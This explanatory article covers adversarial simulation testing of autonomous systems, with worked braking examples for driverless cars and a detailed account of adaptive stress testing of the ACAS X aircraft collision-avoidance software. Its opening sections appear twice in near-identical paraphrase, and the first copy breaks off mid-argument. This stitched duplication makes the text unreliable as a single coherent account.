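# Adversarial simulation testing of autonomous systems: what it finds, what it cannot prove, and how far its results hold where lives are at risk

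## What adversarial testing in simulation is, and why it is used

Adversarial simulation testing is a way to look for dangerous faults in machines that act on their own, such as driverless cars, aircraft collision-avoidance software and automatic insulin pumps. Engineers run the machine's software in a simulated world and let an algorithm choose the conditions it faces, such as a pedestrian stepping out, a burst of sensor noise or a driver cutting in. After each run, the algorithm uses the result to pick conditions more likely to cause an accident. The aim is to find failures the designers did not think of, before those failures can cause harm. Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues (2026), in *SimFusion*, call simulation the primary means of validating automated driving systems.

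### The parts of a test

*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) describes all such tests using the same few parts. The system under test is the autonomous system, or the part of it, whose failures the tester seeks. The environment is what surrounds it, such as the road, the weather and other traffic. A disturbance is anything in the simulated environment that the tester can vary, such as another car's path, noise in a sensor or a pilot's delay. A safety property is a precise statement of what must never happen. In the survey's example, two aircraft must never be within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other at the same moment. The statement must be that exact because a computer will check thousands of runs against it without human supervision.

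The simulator takes a sequence of disturbances, computes step by step how the system and its environment respond to each other, and returns the resulting history. If that history violates the safety property, the run is a failure.

Corso and colleagues then separate three tasks. If x is a sequence of disturbances, f(x) is the history the simulator produces from it.

Falsification is the task of finding at least one failure, meaning any x for which f(x) violates the safety property. It needs only a simulator and a safety property.

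Finding the most likely failure also requires a model p(x) of how probable each sequence of disturbances is in the real world. The tester looks for the sequence with the largest p(x) among those that end in failure. Adaptive stress testing, developed for aircraft collision avoidance, is one such method.

Estimating how often failures occur uses the same model. The aim is to find the probability that f(x) violates the property when x is drawn from p(x). Errors in p(x) therefore cause errors in the estimate, no matter how good the simulator is.

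### A car, a pedestrian and a wet road

A car is travelling at 15 metres per second (54 km/h) when a pedestrian steps out 30 metres ahead. The car needs vt + v²/2a metres to stop, where v is its speed, t is the delay before it starts braking, and a is its deceleration. On a dry road in good light, the delay might be 0.5 seconds and the deceleration 7 m/s². The car then travels 7.5 metres before braking and 16.1 metres while braking, so it stops after 23.6 metres, 6.4 metres short of the pedestrian. If the road is wet and a low sun shines into the camera, the deceleration might fall to 4 m/s² and the delay might grow to 1 second. The stopping distance is then 43.1 metres, and the car hits the pedestrian at about 10 m/s.

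If the brakes engage as soon as the software registers the pedestrian, the delay is the time to detect, which runs from the start of a hazard until the system or its supervisor registers it. The braking time, 2.1 seconds on the dry road and about 3.8 on the wet one, is the time to recover, which runs from detection until the system is back in a safe state.

A tester who did not know about the second case could find it by random sampling. Suppose the road is wet in one run out of 20, the long delay occurs in one out of 50, and the two are independent. Both then occur together in one run out of 1,000 on average, so the tester should expect to need about 1,000 runs to find the case. Milder failures would turn up sooner, because either disturbance is enough to cause one. The wet road alone gives 35.6 metres, and the long delay alone gives 31.1 metres.

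An adversarial search needs a score for how close each run came to failure, but no probabilities. For collisions, the usual score is the miss distance, which is the gap at the closest approach. Here that is 30 metres minus the stopping distance, so an overshoot gives a negative number. Starting from the safe case, the search tries two changes, 0.1 seconds more delay and 1 m/s² less braking, keeps whichever leaves less room, and repeats.

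| Run | Delay (s) | Braking (m/s²) | Stopping distance (m) | Room to spare (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 7 | 23.6 | 6.4 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 7 | 25.1 | 4.9 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 6 | 26.2 | 3.8 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 6 | 27.8 | 2.2 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 5 | 30.0 | 0.0 |
| 6 | 0.6 | 5 | 31.5 | −1.5 |
| 7 | 0.5 | 4 | 35.6 | −5.6 |
| 8 to 12 | 0.6 to 1.0 | 4 | 37.1 to 43.1 | −7.1 to −13.1 |

In the sixth run the car drives past the pedestrian, and the twelfth is the case described above. Comparing twelve runs with a thousand makes the search look more efficient than it usually would be, because stopping distance here grows smoothly with both disturbances and the search only has to keep changing them in the direction that lengthens it. With real driving software, a search this simple would get stuck at points where no small change makes the outcome worse, so practical algorithms also try larger changes.

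The example also shows how the three tasks differ. Falsification is complete at run 6. If the road is classed as dry or wet and the delay as short or long, the most likely failure is on a wet road with the ordinary short delay, which occurs in 4.9% of runs. The probability of failure, given a pedestrian at 30 metres, is 6.9%. These probabilities assume that the road condition and the delay are independent. If spray from the wet road slows the camera, the two disturbances occur together, and the worst case could be as common as one run in 50.

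Sorokin and colleagues ran a similar search at full scale. In CARLA, a detailed driving simulator, a car driven by the open-source software Autoware Mini encountered a crossing pedestrian. The search could vary the car's speed, the pedestrian's speed and the distance at which the pedestrian set off. A genetic algorithm kept the most dangerous scenarios of each generation, recombined them and altered them slightly. A run counted as a failure if the car came within a metre of the pedestrian while still moving. Six three-hour searches each tried between 320 and 380 scenarios and found between 32 and 150 failures. Because the counts varied so much between identical searches, readers shouldn't infer much from any single one. The counts also aren't accident rates, because the algorithm was designed to find dangerous scenarios.

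The choice of simulator mattered even more. The same kind of search tried about 660 scenarios per run in a simpler simulator, which gave the car the true position of every obstacle instead of simulating its sensors. On average, only 17 of the failures it found also occurred in CARLA.

### Why designers cannot list the failures in advance

Two disturbances with a few values each have few enough combinations to list by hand, but the number grows quickly when disturbances unfold over time. Suppose one other car can hold its course, speed up, brake, drift left or drift right each second. Over 20 seconds, those five options give 5²⁰ possible histories, about 95 trillion, and a computer that checked a million a second would need three years to get through them. A second such car raises the number to roughly 9 × 10²⁷. The number multiplies with every added second, which is why Corso and colleagues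 call the search space combinatorially large.

Reasoning about groups of histories instead of single ones works badly when the system reacts to what happens around it. For example, the test car brakes, the car behind swerves, and the test car sees a new obstacle and changes its plan. Whether the encounter ends well may depend on a tenth of a second near the start. Machine-learned parts make this reasoning harder because no engineer wrote down the rules they follow. Corso and colleagues add that testers usually start work on a system late in its development, when the easy faults are gone and the remaining ones are extremely rare.

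### What road testing alone would take

One alternative to working from lists is to drive the system and count failures, but this takes many trials. If each trial fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that n trials all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. When they do all pass, the 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p when p is small, the bound is about 3/n. At 95% confidence, a thousand trials without a failure therefore support the claim that the system fails less than about three times in a thousand, but no stronger claim.

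*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for RAND, an American research organisation, applied this reasoning to driverless cars. US roads had seen 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Dividing three by that rate gives about 275 million miles, the distance a fleet would have to drive without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it was no deadlier than human drivers. A hundred cars running day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. To measure the death rate to within 20%, the same fleet would have to drive until about 96 people had died, which would take about 8.8 billion miles and 400 years. Google's test cars had covered 1.3 million miles at the time.

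Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, has since driven distances on the scale that once looked out of reach. The calculation was also about deaths. Injuries are some seventy times as common, and Kalra and Paddock accepted that a few million miles could settle the comparison for them. The problem that has changed least is that the evidence arrives after the cars are already among the public. The calculation also assumes a constant failure rate. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, point out that this may not hold when developers keep updating the software, so miles driven by last year's version are weaker evidence about this year's.

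### Choosing between methods

Random simulation is similar to road testing but costs less. The 3/n rule applies to it too, as long as the tester samples conditions as often as they occur in reality. The rule does not apply to an adversarial search, because its runs are not a representative sample of driving.

This makes sampling, on the road or in a simulator, better than its reputation. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of large IBM software systems in which more than 60% of the faults were "5,000-year bugs", each causing a failure about once in 5,000 years of operation. A clever search might find dozens of those and leave the system hardly safer, while plain sampling first finds the faults that will hurt people soonest. In their own models, neither approach was better in all conditions. Unlike a simulator, road driving can also expose a hazard that nobody thought to model.

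Scenarios written by hand use expert knowledge directly. An engineer who has read crash reports knows that children run out from behind parked vans and can test for it on the first day. People can also read such scenarios and argue about them. Corso (2021), in *Algorithms for black-box safety validation*, concedes this advantage, since sampling a black box yields examples of failure but no general description of what went wrong. However, experts cannot write scenarios for cases they did not foresee. Sofia, Mendez and colleagues (2026), in *Software-Defined Defence*, judge writing scenarios by hand infeasible for military systems, given the range of weather, hardware faults and hostile behaviour that a representative set would have to include.

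Only formal proof can establish that no failure exists. It reasons about every possible run of a mathematical model of the system, so it would catch a single fatal run among trillions. However, the result holds only for that model, which may leave out something found on the real road. System size also limits formal proof. Corso and colleagues note that analysts can verify properties of small neural networks from their internal weights, but that networks with millions or billions of parameters are generally too large.

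Adversarial search covers a wide range of situations without offering proof, and it can also mislead. Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025), in *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, argue that most methods built to create critical situations ignore what the vehicle can physically do, and so reject it for crashes it could not have avoided. In the wet-road case, for example, braking alone takes 28.1 of the 30 metres, so at 15 m/s the car would have had to react within about an eighth of a second. A faster camera would probably not have prevented the crash. The failure is still informative, because a car that had slowed to just under 12 m/s for the rain would have stopped in time even with the one-second delay. Whether this counts as a fault depends on whether the designers meant the car to drive at 15 m/s on such a road. That is part of the car's operational design domain, which is the set of roads,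 weather, speeds and other conditions for which they built it.

Li and colleagues raise a second objection, which I find harder to answer.

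## What adversarial testing in simulation is, and why it is used

Engineers use adversarial simulation testing to look for dangerous faults in systems that act on their own, such as driverless cars, collision-avoidance software for aircraft and automatic insulin pumps. They run the system's software in a simulated world and let an algorithm choose the conditions it must face, such as a pedestrian stepping out, a burst of sensor noise or a driver who cuts in. After each run, the algorithm uses the result to pick conditions more likely to cause an accident. The aim is to find failures that the designers did not think of while those failures can still do no harm. Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues (2026), in *SimFusion*, call simulation the primary means of validating automated driving systems.

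### The parts of a test

*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) describes all such tests with the same few parts. The system under test is the autonomous system, or the part of it, in which the tester is looking for failures. The environment is what surrounds that system, such as the road, the weather and other traffic. A disturbance is anything in the simulated environment that the tester can vary, such as another car's path, noise in a sensor or a pilot's delay. A safety property is a precise statement of what must never happen. The survey gives the example that two aircraft must never be within 500 feet of each other horizontally and within 100 feet vertically at the same moment. The statement must be this exact because a computer will check thousands of runs against it with nobody watching.

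The simulator takes a sequence of disturbances, computes step by step how the system and its environment respond to each other, and returns the resulting history. If that history violates the safety property, the run is a failure.

The survey separates three tasks. Write x for a sequence of disturbances and f(x) for the history that the simulator produces from it.

Falsification is the task of finding at least one failure, meaning any x for which f(x) violates the safety property. It requires only a simulator and a property.

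To find the most likely failure, the tester also needs a model p(x) of how probable each sequence of disturbances is in the real world. The tester then looks for the sequence with the largest p(x) among those that end in failure. Adaptive stress testing, developed for aircraft collision avoidance, works this way.

Testers use the same model to estimate how often failures occur, that is, the probability that f(x) violates the property when x is drawn at random from p(x). Any error in p(x) carries over into this estimate, no matter how accurate the simulator is.

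### A car, a pedestrian and a wet road

A car is travelling at 15 metres per second (54 km/h) when a pedestrian steps out 30 metres ahead. The car needs vt + v²/(2a) metres to stop, where v is its speed, t is the delay before the brakes act and a is the deceleration. On a dry road in good light, the delay might be 0.5 seconds and the deceleration 7 m/s². The car then covers 7.5 metres before braking and 16.1 while braking, and stops with 6.4 metres to spare. A wet road could reduce the deceleration to 4 m/s², and a low sun in front of the camera could increase the delay to one second. With both, the stopping distance is 43.1 metres, and the car hits the pedestrian at about 10 m/s.

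The time to detect runs from the onset of a hazard until the system or its supervisor registers it, and the time to recover runs from detection until the system is back in a safe state. If the brakes engage as soon as the software registers the pedestrian, the delay before braking is the time to detect, and the braking itself, 2.1 seconds on the dry road and about 3.8 on the wet one, is the time to recover.

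A tester who did not know about the second case could find it by random sampling. Suppose the road is wet in one run out of 20, the long delay occurs in one out of 50, and the two are independent. The tester should then expect to need about 1,000 runs to see both together. Milder failures would turn up sooner, because either disturbance is enough to cause one. The wet road alone gives 35.6 metres, and the long delay alone gives 31.1.

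An adversarial search does not need the probabilities, but it does need a score for how close each run came to disaster. For collisions, a common choice is the miss distance, the gap at the closest approach. Here that is 30 metres minus the stopping distance, which is negative if the stopping distance exceeds 30 metres. The search could start from the safe case and try two changes separately, adding 0.1 seconds of delay and reducing braking by 1 m/s². It would keep the change that gives the lower score, then repeat the process.

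| Run | Delay (s) | Braking (m/s²) | Stopping distance (m) | Room to spare (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 7 | 23.6 | 6.4 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 7 | 25.1 | 4.9 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 6 | 26.2 | 3.8 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 6 | 27.8 | 2.2 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 5 | 30.0 | 0.0 |
| 6 | 0.6 | 5 | 31.5 | −1.5 |
| 7 | 0.5 | 4 | 35.6 | −5.6 |
| 8 to 12 | 0.6 to 1.0 | 4 | 37.1 to 43.1 | −7.1 to −13.1 |

On the sixth run the car overshoots the pedestrian's position, and the twelfth is the case described above. Comparing twelve runs with a thousand overstates the search's usual advantage, because stopping distance here grows smoothly with both disturbances and the search can keep lowering the score through small changes. With real driving software, the score has many local minima, where no small change lowers it further even though lower scores exist elsewhere. A search this simple would get stuck in one, so practical algorithms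 also make larger jumps.

The three tasks have different answers here. Falsification ends at run 6, when it finds a failure. If the road is either dry or wet and the delay either short or long, the most likely failure is a wet road with the ordinary short delay, which occurs in 4.9% of runs. The probability of failure, given a pedestrian at 30 metres, is 6.9%. Both percentages assume that the two disturbances are independent. If spray from the wet road slows the camera, they occur together, and the worst case, a wet road with a long delay, could be as common as one run in 50.

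Sorokin and colleagues ran a similar search at full scale. In CARLA, a detailed driving simulator, a car controlled by the open-source software Autoware Mini met a crossing pedestrian. The search could vary the car's speed, the pedestrian's speed and the distance at which the pedestrian set off. A genetic algorithm kept the most dangerous scenarios of each generation, recombined them and altered them slightly. A run counted as a failure if the car came within a metre of the pedestrian while still moving. Six three-hour searches each tried between 320 and 380 scenarios and found between 32 and 150 failures. A single count means little when identical searches vary this much. The counts are also not accident rates, because the algorithm was designed to find dangerous scenarios.

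The choice of simulator mattered even more. A simpler simulator gave the software the true position of every obstacle instead of simulating the car's sensors. There, the same kind of search tried about 660 scenarios per run, but on average only 17 failures per run also occurred in CARLA.

### Why designers cannot list the failures in advance

When two disturbances can each take only a handful of values, anyone could list all the combinations. There are far more possibilities when disturbances unfold over time. Suppose that each second another car can hold its course, speed up, brake, drift left or drift right. Over 20 seconds, these five options give 5²⁰ possible histories, about 95 trillion. At a million a second, a computer would need three years to check them all. A second such car raises the number to roughly 9 × 10²⁷.

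Reasoning about groups of histories instead of single ones works badly when the system reacts to what happens around it. The test car brakes, the car behind swerves, the test car detects a new obstacle and changes its plan, and whether the encounter ends well may depend on a difference of a tenth of a second near the start. Machine-learned parts make this reasoning harder because no engineer wrote the rules they follow. Corso and colleagues add that testers often come to a system late in its development, when the remaining failures can be extremely rare.

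### What road testing alone would take

One answer is to test by driving instead of working from the lists. If each trial fails independently with probability p, the chance that all n trials pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%. Since ln 0.05 ≈ −3 and ln(1 − p) ≈ −p for small p, the bound is about 3/n. A thousand trials without a failure therefore support only the claim, at 95% confidence, that the system fails at most about three times in a thousand.

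*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the American research organisation RAND, applied this reasoning to driverless cars. US roads had seen 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that it was no deadlier than human drivers, a driverless fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death (three divided by that rate). A hundred cars running day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to do this. To measure its death rate to within 20%, the fleet would have to keep driving until about 96 people had died, which would take about 8.8 billion miles and 400 years. Google's test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles at the time.

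Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, has since driven distances on the scale that once looked out of reach. The calculation was also about deaths. Injuries are about seventy times as common, and Kalra and Paddock accepted that a few million miles could be enough to compare injury rates. The objection that has held up best is that evidence on this scale arrives only after the cars are already on public roads. The calculation also assumes that the system being tested doesn't change. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) points out that the failure rate may not stay constant when developers keep updating the software. Miles driven by an older version are therefore weaker evidence about the current one.

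### Choosing between methods

Random simulation is a cheaper way to do the same sampling. The 3/n rule still applies if the tester draws conditions as often as they occur in reality, but the result is only as accurate as the simulator. The rule does not apply to an adversarial search, because its runs are far from a representative sample of driving.

Sampling also has the advantage that it tends to find the most frequent faults first. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of large IBM software systems in which more than 60% of the faults were "5,000-year bugs", each causing a failure about once in 5,000 years of operation. A clever search might find dozens of these and leave the system hardly safer. In their own analysis, Zhao and colleagues found that neither approach was better in all conditions. Driving on real roads can also expose a hazard that nobody thought to put in the simulator.

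Writing test scenarios by hand lets experts use what they know directly. An engineer who has read crash reports knows that children run out from behind parked vans and can test for it on the first day. People can also read and debate these scenarios, whereas *Algorithms for black-box safety validation* (Corso, 2021) acknowledges that sampling a black box yields examples of failure but no general description of what went wrong. But writing scenarios by hand is slow and cannot cover cases the experts did not foresee. *Software-Defined Defence* (Sofia, Mendez and colleagues, 2026) judges it infeasible for military systems because a representative set would have to include a wide range of environments, hardware faults and hostile behaviour.

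Of these methods, only formal proof can establish that no failure exists. The analyst describes the system mathematically and reasons about every possible run at once, which would catch even one fatal run among trillions. But the proof applies only to the description, which may omit something found on the real road. The system may also be too large to verify. According to Corso and colleagues, analysts can verify properties of small neural networks from their internal weights, but generally not those of networks with millions or billions of parameters.

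Adversarial search lets testers examine such systems when they otherwise could not, but it does not provide proof, and its results can mislead. Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025), in *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, argue that most methods built to create critical situations ignore what the vehicle can physically do, and so reject it for crashes it could not have avoided. The wet-road case comes close to this, because braking alone takes 28.1 of the 30 metres, and at 15 m/s the car would have had to react within about an eighth of a second. The failure is still informative, because a car that had slowed to just under 12 m/s for the rain would have stopped in time even with the one-second delay. Whether the failure counts as a fault depends on the operational design domain, meaning the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which the designers meant the car to operate.

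Another of their objections, which is harder to answer, is that testers tend to assume a system that passes a hard test will pass an easier one. Li and colleagues tested eight open autopilots and found that most did not behave so consistently. A search that targets the hardest conditions can therefore miss a failure in mild ones. The search also covers only the disturbances that testers allow it to vary, and *Scenario Generation for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems Using Real-World Failure Records* (2026) reports that testers generally choose these without drawing directly on crash records. If the simulated road is always dry, the search cannot find a collision that happens only on a wet one. For these and other reasons, a search that finds no failures is weak evidence of safety, as the simulated gearbox discussed next shows.

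Search nonetheless became the usual choice for large systems, mainly because it requires little knowledge of their internals or access to them. The tester treats the system as a black box, putting in disturbances and using the resulting score to choose the next ones. Nobody has to understand a neural network's weights, and a manufacturer can submit its software to an outside examiner without revealing the code. In a post on this research, the Stanford AI Lab gives two reasons for preferring black-box methods: they scale to complex systems, and they can use new advances in machine learning.

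Speed also matters because one simulated drive can take several minutes. In *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, Naziri, Lambertenghi and colleagues (2025) took simulated drives that had ended safely, found the moments when the car came closest to a collision, and reran them with small changes, such as a different steering angle for the nearest vehicle. Choosing the moments by predicted risk exposed 129% more failures than choosing them at random, and was about two and a half times as fast.

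## Aircraft collision avoidance: searching for the most likely failure

Airliners carry software that warns pilots of an imminent collision and tells them how to avoid it. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2015) introduced adaptive stress testing to examine a new version of this software still in development. The method looks for the most likely failure rather than any failure, which matters because almost any two aircraft can collide if one flies wildly enough.

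### From TCAS to ACAS X

Two mid-air collisions over California, at San Diego in 1978 and Cerritos in 1986, led the United States to require collision avoidance equipment on large aircraft. The result was the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which airlines around the world still use. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works. TCAS tracks nearby aircraft by radio and projects both flight paths forward in straight lines. If the projected paths come too close, it gives the pilot a resolution advisory, such as an instruction to climb at 1,500 feet per minute. If both aircraft carry TCAS, they also exchange messages so that one goes up and the other down. Earlier simulations suggest that TCAS cuts the risk of collision by a factor of about 8 when one aircraft carries it, and about 62 when both do and their pilots follow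 its advisories.

TCAS consists of many hand-written rules, and changing one can have effects that are hard to predict. *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013) reports that a few changes for version 7.1 took nearly six years to develop and validate. The rules also produced more and more unnecessary alerts as traffic grew. In 2009 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) therefore began formal research on a successor, ACAS X. The version for airliners is ACAS Xa.

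ACAS X replaces the rules with a table of numbers. Its developers assign a large penalty to a near mid-air collision and smaller penalties to issuing an advisory, strengthening it or reversing it. A computer then works backwards from the moment of collision, calculating the expected penalty of every possible instruction for each combination of relative altitude, vertical speeds, time remaining and previous advisory. In flight, the software looks up the current situation once a second and chooses the instruction with the lowest expected penalty. Because sensors leave the other aircraft's position uncertain, it averages the penalties over several possible positions, weighted by their probability.

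### Why some near mid-air collisions remain

A near mid-air collision, the event in the safety property quoted earlier, occurs when two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. According to Katz and colleagues, fewer than one in ten such events would be an actual collision. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2020) explain in *Adaptive Stress Testing* that no collision avoidance system can rule out near mid-air collisions, because surveillance data is noisy, pilots take time to respond, and alerts must be kept rare.

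The pilots' delay alone takes up much of the available time. In the simulator, pilots begin to respond five seconds after an advisory, then accelerate at a quarter of *g* until they reach 1,500 feet per minute, or 25 feet per second. A single aircraft in level flight needs about 10.5 seconds after the advisory to move 100 feet vertically: five seconds of delay, 3.1 seconds to reach that speed, which covers 39 feet, and 2.4 seconds to cover the remaining 61 feet. All of this counts as recovery time, because the software has already detected the hazard when it issues the advisory.

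If another aircraft swerves into its path with less time left than that, the first aircraft cannot escape by climbing at that rate. The software could issue advisories earlier, but it would then also issue them for many aircraft that were going to pass safely, and pilots stop trusting alerts when too many are needless.

### A model of how aircraft meet

Lee and colleagues took the probabilities of the disturbances from the Lincoln Laboratory Correlated Aircraft Encounter Model, which researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had built from nine months of radar tracks covering much of the continental United States. The researchers identified encounters in which two aircraft came close to each other and recorded variables such as speed, altitude and vertical rate. They then fitted two Bayesian networks, statistical models that specify which variables depend on which others. The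 first describes how an encounter begins, including patterns such as the tendency of aircraft at high altitude to fly faster. The second gives the probability of each change in an aircraft's motion from one moment to the next. To generate an encounter, the computer draws a starting situation from the first network and uses the second to move it forward one step at a time.

A drawback of radar records is that some of the pilots were already obeying TCAS. EUROCONTROL, Europe's air traffic organisation, later built its own version of the model from more than 12 million flight hours of radar data. According to its *European Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) Xa Change Proposal (CP)1 validation report* (2022), analysts removed the effect of an advisory wherever a recorded message showed that the pilot had received one. Otherwise the simulated aircraft would have started avoiding each other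 before the system under test acted.

### How the search works

Adaptive stress testing models the encounter as a Markov decision process, a standard way to describe a series of decisions using states, actions, a rule for how each action leads to the next state, and a reward. The state is everything in the simulator at a given second. The action is the disturbance for the next second, meaning how each pilot would turn, climb or change speed without an advisory. The simulator computes what follows, including any advisory and the pilot's response to it. A reinforcement learning algorithm picks the disturbances and learns by trial and error which ones lead to the most reward.

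At every step before the end of an encounter, the algorithm receives a reward of log p(x | s), the logarithm of how likely disturbance x is in state s. At the end, it receives a fixed bonus if there was a near mid-air collision, and otherwise a penalty equal to the miss distance.

The likelihood of a whole path is the product of the likelihoods of its steps, but reinforcement learning maximises a sum. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and because a larger product always has a larger logarithm, the path with the highest sum is also the most likely path. The table shows this for three invented paths of three steps each, with the bonus set at zero and distances in feet.

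| Path | Likelihood of each step | Product | Sum of logs | Ending | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.001 | −6.9 | Near mid-air collision | −6.9 |
| B | 0.5, 0.5, 0.001 | 0.00025 | −8.3 | Near mid-air collision | −8.3 |
| C | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.125 | −2.1 | Miss by 300 feet | −302.1 |

Path C is the most ordinary of the three but scores worst because nothing went wrong. Of the two failures, the one with three mildly unusual manoeuvres scores higher than the one with a single extraordinary manoeuvre. The miss distance also guides the search before it has found any failure, but it is an imperfect guide. Two aircraft 400 feet apart at the same altitude count as a near mid-air collision, while an aircraft passing 150 feet directly above another does not, even though they are closer together.

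The FAA supplied ACAS X to the testers as compiled software that hides its internal state, so they could not save the state at a promising moment and return to it later, as an ordinary search would. Lee and colleagues instead controlled the simulator's random numbers. A computer generates these numbers from a starting value called a seed, and the same seed always produces the same numbers. The algorithm chooses a seed for each second instead of choosing the disturbance directly. To return to an earlier moment, it restarts the encounter and replays the seeds used up to that moment.

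With seeds, however, the algorithm cannot increase a disturbance gradually, the way the search in the wet-road example did, because seed 5 is not a slightly harsher version of seed 4. It can only extend sequences that have done well so far.

It does this with Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from computer programs that play board games. The root of the tree is the start of the encounter, and each branch is a seed for the next second. At each point, the algorithm follows the branch with the highest value of

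Q + c√(ln N / n),

where Q is the average reward from earlier runs through that branch, N is the number of visits to the point, and n is the number of visits to the branch. The square root favours branches that the search has seldom tried, and the constant c sets how strongly it does so. When the algorithm reaches a point outside the tree, it adds that point and completes the encounter with random seeds. It then uses the resulting reward to update the averages along the path.

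The algorithm also needs a rule for when to try a new seed. There are so many seeds that it could try a new one every time and never return to a good one. Lee and colleagues therefore allowed a new branch at a point only while it had fewer than 0.5 × N^0.85 branches, where N is the number of runs that had passed through that point. After 2,000 runs, this allows about 320 different versions of the first second, each with about six runs on average.

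### What the search found

Lee and colleagues drew 100 two-aircraft encounters, each lasting at most 50 seconds, from the radar-based model and ran 2,000 search iterations on each. The search found a near mid-air collision in 18 of the 100 encounters. Like the CARLA counts, that figure is not a failure rate, and the testers had also chosen starting positions likely to lead to trouble.

Several of the failures depended on timing. In one, the software told a pilot whose aircraft was above the other to climb. The two aircraft crossed in altitude during the pilot's five-second delay, so the pilot began climbing from below, towards the other aircraft. The software later reversed the advisory, but the pilot's delay in following the reversal left too little time to prevent a near mid-air collision 36 seconds into the encounter. The aircraft had also been turning towards each other, which shortened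 the time available. Lee and colleagues found that failures with such combinations of causes were more common than failures with a single cause.

In another encounter, one aircraft was turning at about one and a half times the standard rate while the other descended fast. In others, the pilot flew against the advisory during the delay before obeying it. ACAS X resolved most such cases, and failures usually required a very aggressive manoeuvre. The search also found level aircraft that suddenly climbed or dived toward each other just as they were about to pass. The software had no time to prevent these failures, and designing it to try would produce many more alerts in ordinary flight.

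The testers also ran 100 encounters with three aircraft, using 1,000 iterations each, and found near mid-air collisions in 25. The aircraft started equally spaced on a circle and headed for its centre, instead of starting from positions supplied by a radar-based model, so the 25 and the 18 are not comparable. The most useful discovery concerned the messages ACAS X sends between pairs of aircraft to tell them which way to go. If one aircraft receives contradictory messages from the other two, it normally stays level while they fly above and below it. In the failures, all three received contradictory messages and the software gave them all the same vertical rate, so they kept closing horizontally without gaining vertical separation.

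The ACAS X developers already knew of this problem, and both they and the TCAS developers were working on it. The search found this known design fault without any information about how the messages worked.

### Reading the results

Lee and colleagues are cautious about the other 82 two-aircraft encounters. The algorithm returns the best path it has found, whether or not that path ends in a near mid-air collision. When it does not, either no near mid-air collision was possible or the search missed it, and nobody knows which. In theory, this kind of tree search approaches the best answer as the number of iterations grows without limit. After 2,000 iterations it can still miss a near mid-air collision that is possible, so it lacks completeness.

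The same uncertainty affects the 18 failures, because there may be a more likely path to each. Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*, note that the likelihood of the most likely failure would be an upper limit for all others, but warn that the search can settle on a solution that is better than its neighbours without being the best overall. If it does, the limit no longer holds.

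Lee and colleagues give the crossing encounter a probability density of 5.3 × 10⁻¹⁸, which does not mean that its odds are about one in 190 million billion. Quantities such as vertical speed vary continuously, so the probability of any exact value is zero, and the model can only give a density, or probability per unit of speed. That density is 60 times larger when speed is measured in feet per second than in feet per minute. If the model drew one vertical speed each second for 36 seconds, switching from feet per minute to feet per second would multiply the density of the whole path by 60³⁶, or about 10⁶⁴, without making the encounter any more likely.

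Lee and colleagues therefore call the figure an unnormalised measure of likelihood. It can rank paths of the same length from the same starting position, but it does not measure how often an airline should expect any of them. Nor does a high density identify the most common type of failure, because thousands of slightly different paths may lead to one type, each with a low density, and together they can be more probable than a single path with a higher density.

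The tree search has a clearer advantage over random sampling when the goal is to find how a particular encounter can go wrong than when any failure will do. Lee and colleagues gave both methods the same computing time on a laptop, using 100 two-aircraft encounters. The tree search found more near mid-air collisions as its time increased, while random sampling found none. However, both methods started each encounter from fixed positions, and a random sampler that can also draw new starting positions does better. Lee and colleagues cite simulations of nearly six million encounters from the radar-based model, in which a later version of ACAS X had about 1.7 near mid-air collisions per 10,000 encounters. At that rate, 200,000 random encounters, as many runs as the main experiment used, would contain about 35. This is only a rough comparison, because the settings of the two simulators may have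 differed.

### Searching for cases where the old system does better

Deciding whether to replace TCAS also requires knowing where ACAS X performs worse. In *Differential Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems*, Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues adapted the method to search for such cases. They run two copies of the simulator in parallel with the same seeds, one with ACAS X and the other with TCAS. The algorithm's reward rises when ACAS X fails and falls by the same amount when TCAS fails. It is also higher the closer the aircraft come in the ACAS X copy and the further apart they stay in the TCAS copy. As before, the reward includes log-likelihoods, here for both paths.

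In the fuller set of experiments, Lee and colleagues searched 2,700 encounters and kept the ten best paths from each. Of these 27,000 paths, 28 ended in a near mid-air collision with ACAS X but not with TCAS. When they swapped the two systems and searched again, they found 39 paths on which only TCAS failed. The ten paths from one encounter can be almost the same, so the number of separate encounters is a better measure. The ACAS X failures came from 10 encounters and the TCAS failures from 22. If both systems were equally easy to defeat, chance would produce a difference at least that large about one time in 20.

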